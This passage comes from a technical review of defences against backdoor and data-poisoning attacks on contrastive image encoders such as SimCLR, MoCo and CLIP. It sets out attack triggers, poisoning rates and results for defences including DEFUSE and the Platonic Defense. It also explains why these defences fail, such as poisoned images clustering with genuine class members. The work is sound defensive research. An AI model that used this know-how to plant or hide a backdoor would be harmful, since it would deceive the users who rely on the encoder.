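As when measuring an attack, the baseline for $S_T$ is the clean encoder's rate, not zero. Even if both conditions hold, triggered images may get wrong answers other than the attacker's, so a user who cares about correct answers also needs to know the accuracy on triggered images. All of these quantities depend on $T$, so a defender who doesn't know the task can check them only on tasks they have thought of.

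Early defences usually met one condition but did worse on the other. In 2021, Saha and colleagues tried distillation, which trains a new network, the student, to imitate the poisoned encoder on clean, unlabelled images. The student learns to reproduce how similar the encoder finds each image to a random set of other images. It never receives an image with the trigger, so it shouldn't learn what the trigger does. Distillation using clean images amounting to 25% of the dataset cut false positives from 1,683 to 38, close to the average of 23 for clean encoders in one of their other experiments. But accuracy on clean images fell from 50.1% to 44.6%, a loss we might call a mild indiscriminate attack if a poisoner had caused it.

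In 2022, He and colleagues tested defences against their own indiscriminate attack, Contrastive Poisoning. Matrix completion, which deletes some of an image's pixels and estimates them from the rest, restored average accuracy to 86.9%. Adversarial training, which trains the encoder to withstand small worst-case changes to its inputs, restored it to 80.8%. Training on clean data gave about 92%. If the "attacker" is an owner protecting their images, these results mean that the protection has failed.

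In 2022, Liu and colleagues tested five defences against PoisonedEncoder, their attack with composite pictures. Each defence either made the encoder less useful or needed a large clean dataset. Pretraining without random cropping, for example, made the encoder much worse.

### Why defences for classifiers transfer badly

In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) asked whether existing defences for classifiers would work on contrastive encoders. To compare the two settings, they described every backdoor attack by two choices: which images to poison and how to apply the trigger. The trigger may be a fixed patch, a change to certain frequencies in the image, or a pattern that a network generates for each image. For the patch and the frequency trigger, they poisoned images from the target class in both settings and left the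 labels correct, so that the main difference was the training method.

They conclude that a supervised classifier learns the trigger from the poisoned images and image content from the clean ones, more or less separately. A contrastive encoder has to learn both from the poisoned images. In supervised training, the label ties the trigger to the target class. Without labels, only the rest of the image can do this, so a poisoned image of a truck must still look enough like a truck for training to place it near other trucks.

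Li and colleagues' measurements fit this account. In supervised training, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones, while in contrastive training the two fell at a similar pace. They also found that, with MoCo on CIFAR-100, poisoned images made up about 31% of the nearest neighbours of clean images from the target class, roughly the same share as genuine members of the class. In supervised models, poisoned images were about as rare among these neighbours as images from other classes.

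Enlarging the trigger patch made the supervised attack more successful until its success rate levelled off near 100%. With SimCLR, a patch of 5 by 5 pixels succeeded 57.0% of the time, but one of 10 by 10 succeeded only 0.1% of the time. As with CTRL, too strong a trigger defeated the attack. But the larger patch was still harmful. With a single-pixel patch, 9.8% of images received the target label, about what we'd expect for one class in ten if the trigger did nothing. The 0.1% rate therefore suggests that the larger patch pushed even genuine members of the target class into other classes, which a defender who measured only the attacker's success rate would miss.

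Li and colleagues then applied several defences to both kinds of model. One of them, Anti-Backdoor Learning, flags the training images whose loss falls fastest. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and 1% flagged, it found 92.8% of the poison in supervised training but only 2.4% in contrastive training. Flagging 5% raised the contrastive figure to 39.6%. Li and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the low poisoning rate, but flagging 5% of the images at random would find only about 5% of the poison. The loss therefore contains some information about which images are poisoned, but too little for this defence to work.

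The next table shows results for two other methods. SCAn looks for a class whose embeddings appear to come from a mixture of two groups. Neural Cleanse raises an alarm when its anomaly index exceeds 2.

| Measure | Supervised, frequency trigger | Contrastive, frequency trigger | Supervised, patch | Contrastive, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn: poison found at 0.5% false alarms | 63.0% | 28.0% | 51.5% | 28.4% |
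| SCAn: poison found at 2% false alarms | 68.0% | 28.0% | 85.5% | 76.7% |
| Neural Cleanse: anomaly index | 1.47 | 0.72 | 4.57 | 1.09 |

Neural Cleanse and SCAn both do worse on contrastive models, but their performance also depends on the trigger. Neural Cleanse misses the frequency trigger in the supervised model too, so only its results for the patch trigger support the claim that contrastive learning is harder to defend. With the patch trigger and a tolerance of 2% false alarms, SCAn does nearly as well on the contrastive model as on the supervised one.

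Activation Clustering failed to identify the target class even though Li and colleagues gave it labels, which a contrastive trainer wouldn't have. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images. Removing about 240 neurons eliminated the supervised backdoor, but in the contrastive models, pruning reduced accuracy about as fast as it reduced the attack's success rate.

Li and colleagues also tested whether training the downstream classifier on another dataset removes the backdoor, again measuring lost accuracy because the classes differed. When they moved from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the trigger lowered accuracy by 32.4 points with a supervised encoder and 35.2 points with a SimCLR encoder. They conclude that such training may not remove the backdoor, but they give no figure for a clean encoder.

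### Removing the tightest cluster

Li and colleagues' own remedy weakens their claim that embedding-based defences are ineffective because poisoned and clean images overlap. They noticed that triggered images form a much denser cluster than any class of clean images, so they trained an encoder on the poisoned data, removed the images in the densest clusters, and trained again.

The table shows results for SimCLR on CIFAR-10. Without a defense, the attack with 1% poison succeeded 98.3% of the time. The minimum cluster size is a setting of the clustering algorithm. The number of poisoned images left is calculated from the detection rates Li and colleagues report.

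| Poisoned share | Minimum cluster size | Poisoned images left | Clean images removed | Attack success after retraining | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 17 | 10.2% | 13.3% | 80.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 0.4% | 43.8% | 81.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 30 | 9.8% | 19.9% | 77.8% |
| 5% | 100 | 55 | 0.4% | 59.8% | 78.1% |

In the last row, the filter removed 97.8% of the poison and the attack still succeeded in most cases, so removing most of the poison doesn't guarantee that the attack fails. The number of poisoned images left isn't a reliable measure of harm either, since 55 did more harm than 100 did in another run.

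A second remedy removes parts of the network that are unusually sensitive to their inputs, and needs no data to find them. It lowered the attack's success rate to 14.3%, with accuracy at 80.4%, but only within a narrow range of settings. Li and colleagues choose the setting by finding where accuracy begins to drop, which requires a labelled task.

The filter doesn't require knowing the task or the target class, but it relies on triggered images closely resembling one another. Tao and colleagues' attack avoids this resemblance. An attack on one chosen photograph has no trigger, so there may be no cluster of similar images for the filter to find.

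### Comparing the encoder with trusted ones

A defender may have other encoders to compare with the suspect one. Two defences of this kind appeared in 2026, both from the group that published Noisy Alignment, a 2025 backdoor attack. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) proposes checking each embedding against those of trusted public encoders. It is named after the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models trained independently come to arrange images in similar ways. Chen and colleagues found substantial agreement between eight models of different types, and almost none between untrained versions of the same networks.

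In this threat model, the attacker controls pretraining and releases an encoder that behaves normally until a trigger moves an image into the cluster of a target class. The defender has no access to the training data and knows neither the trigger nor the target, but has clean images and at least one encoder that the attacker hasn't compromised. The main experiments use two such encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP2.

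The defence trains a network that maps the suspect embedding $z$ and the reference embeddings $r_1, \ldots, r_K$ of an image into a shared space. If $\tilde{z}$ and $\tilde{r}_k$ are the mapped vectors, the network's compatibility score is

$$-E(z, r_1, \ldots, r_K) = \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(\tilde{z}, \tilde{r}_k) + \beta,$$

where $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers. Training raises the score when all the embeddings come from the same clean image and lowers it when they come from different images. Suppose a trigger makes the suspect encoder place a stop sign among speed limit signs. The trusted encoders still place it among stop signs, so the score should be low.

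Chen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal $E$, the average gap between mismatched and matched embeddings is at least the mutual information between the suspect and reference embeddings. So the more the references reveal about the suspect encoder's normal output, the easier a mismatch is to notice. The proof concerns embeddings of unrelated images paired at random, so it applies to a backdoor only if the trigger makes the embedding look like that of an unrelated image.

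A second version of the network both checks and repairs embeddings. It learns to use the references to remove random noise added to clean embeddings, and then treats the effect of a trigger as noise. The user can apply the corrected vector to any task.

Chen and colleagues tested the repair on seven backdoor attacks against image-only encoders, using a linear probe on ImageNet. The average attack success rate fell from 99.18% to 3.43%, and accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.60% to 66.49%. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, to 77.47%. For two attacks on CLIP, the success rate fell to zero, with 54.80% accuracy on triggered images and 64.03% on clean ones. The repair meets both conditions for a successful defence, and most triggered images are also classified correctly, but these results cover only one task.

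It is less clear how much the suspect encoder contributes to the repaired vector. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used four references and varied which of them the attacker had compromised. Accuracy was 62.5% when all four were clean and zero when all four were compromised. In every combination, accuracy on clean and triggered inputs to the suspect encoder differed by at most 0.7 points. This suggests that the repaired vector came almost entirely from the references. The suspect encoder probably mattered more in the main experiments, where accuracy on clean and triggered images differed by about 11 points. Still, a defender with good enough references for the task could use them and discard the suspect encoder.

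The defense also depends on which reference encoders are uncompromised, not just on whether most of them are. Compromising SigLIP2 alone raised the attack's success rate from zero to 25.7%, while compromising the other three together raised it to only 3.9%.

### Reconstructing the image from its embedding

The second defence checks whether an embedding still describes the image it came from. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, August 2026) adapts a public image generator to produce a picture from the suspect encoder's embedding, then compares this picture with the original.

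The comparison can't be pixel by pixel, because an embedding doesn't record exactly where everything is. A faithful reconstruction of a street may put the stop sign in a different place. DEFUSE instead uses a trusted encoder $\phi$, by default DINOv2, and calculates

$$s(x) = \cos\big(\phi(x),\; \phi(G(f(x)))\big),$$

where $f$ is the suspect encoder and $G$ the generator. A low score means that the two pictures show different things. On the caption backdoor against CLIP, this score ranked a triggered image as more suspicious than a clean one 99.7% of the time, compared with 73.5% for a comparison of pixels.

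DEFUSE covers both attackers who only poison data and those who control training. The defender needs no labels or knowledge of the trigger, but must trust the generator and $\phi$, and needs images to adapt the generator. Performance barely changed when 30,000 of these images, about 3.3% of the total, were poisoned.

Across seven attacks, DEFUSE detected between 75.5% and 98.0% of triggered images, and between 77.0% and 92.3% of its alarms were correct. The test sets seem to have contained equal numbers of clean and triggered images, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. For the coloured square, DEFUSE detected 85.2% of triggered images and 81.0% of its alarms were correct, which implies false alarms on about 20% of clean images. If only 1% of images had the trigger, about 4% of the alarms would be correct.

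Chen and colleagues also tried this harder case, with 1% of the data poisoned. They let each defence remove up to 10% of the images and then measured the attack's success rate. In a second version, they added a classifier, trained using 10,000 clean images, to find more of the poison. BadCLIP in the table is an attack on CLIP that uses an optimised trigger.

| Attack | Success without defence | Poison found by DEFUSE | Success after DEFUSE | Success with added classifier |
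|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured square | 51.2% | 43.8% | 49.1% | 0.1% |
| BadEncoder | 84.1% | 39.4% | 87.9% | 0.1% |
| Caption backdoor | 95.2% | 92.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| BadCLIP | 88.9% | 73.4% | 73.1% | 0.0% |

On its own, DEFUSE stopped only the caption backdoor. With the classifier, it stopped all four attacks, and clean accuracy never fell by more than a percentage point. The classifier may be largely responsible for stopping the first two, because combining it with PatchSearch, an older method that looks for visible patches, also cut their success rates to about 1%. The same combination left the two attacks on CLIP with success rates of 93.0% and 76.2%, so DEFUSE's initial detections mattered for those.

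DEFUSE can also replace a suspicious image with a generated one. For the caption backdoor, this reduced the attack's success rate from 95.2% to 8.0% but raised accuracy only from zero to 22.0%. For BadCLIP, the attack never succeeded after the replacement, but accuracy was only 28.4%. Both attacks failed by the attacker's definition, yet a user would still get the wrong answer for more than 70% of the images.

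### Attacks that leave the references in agreement

Neither defence needs to know the target class or the task, but both assume that an attack makes an image's embedding inconsistent with what trusted models detect in that image. This is close to defining success by the embedding's relative position, applied to one image at a time. The trusted models replace the user's classes, so the defences can detect only differences that those models represent.

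If the trigger turns the reconstruction of a stop sign into a banana, almost any reference will give it a low score. If it turns the reconstruction into a speed limit sign, a reference that mainly distinguishes broad kinds of object may give it a high score, because the image still shows a road sign. Chen and colleagues report that DEFUSE also works on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, with a generator adapted only to ImageNet. But the target in their attacks on CLIP is "banana". If they used the same target for the medical images, the result shows that DEFUSE can detect when an X-ray is reconstructed as a banana, which is much easier than detecting when a diseased lung is reconstructed as a healthy one.

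The two defences also learn what is normal from the suspect encoder. If an attacker swapped two coordinates of every image embedding, the new network or generator would learn the swapped arrangement, and clean images would look normal. That result is right for a user who trains a new linear probe, but wrong for a user of zero-shot classification. An indiscriminate attack causes a similar problem because it makes the encoder worse on all images, leaving no normal images to compare with the damaged ones.

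Targeted poisoning of a single photograph should in principle be easier to detect, since the photograph's embedding may differ strongly from the references. But a test that wrongly flags 1% of clean images would produce about 100 false alarms in a collection of 10,000. The defender would have to find the real target among them without knowing what the attacker wanted.

An unpoisoned encoder can also disagree with the references. A hospital's encoder may be better at its task and separate two kinds of tissue that a general-purpose model cannot distinguish. A repair that pulled its embeddings toward the references could remove the distinction the hospital needs while leaving accuracy on ImageNet unchanged.
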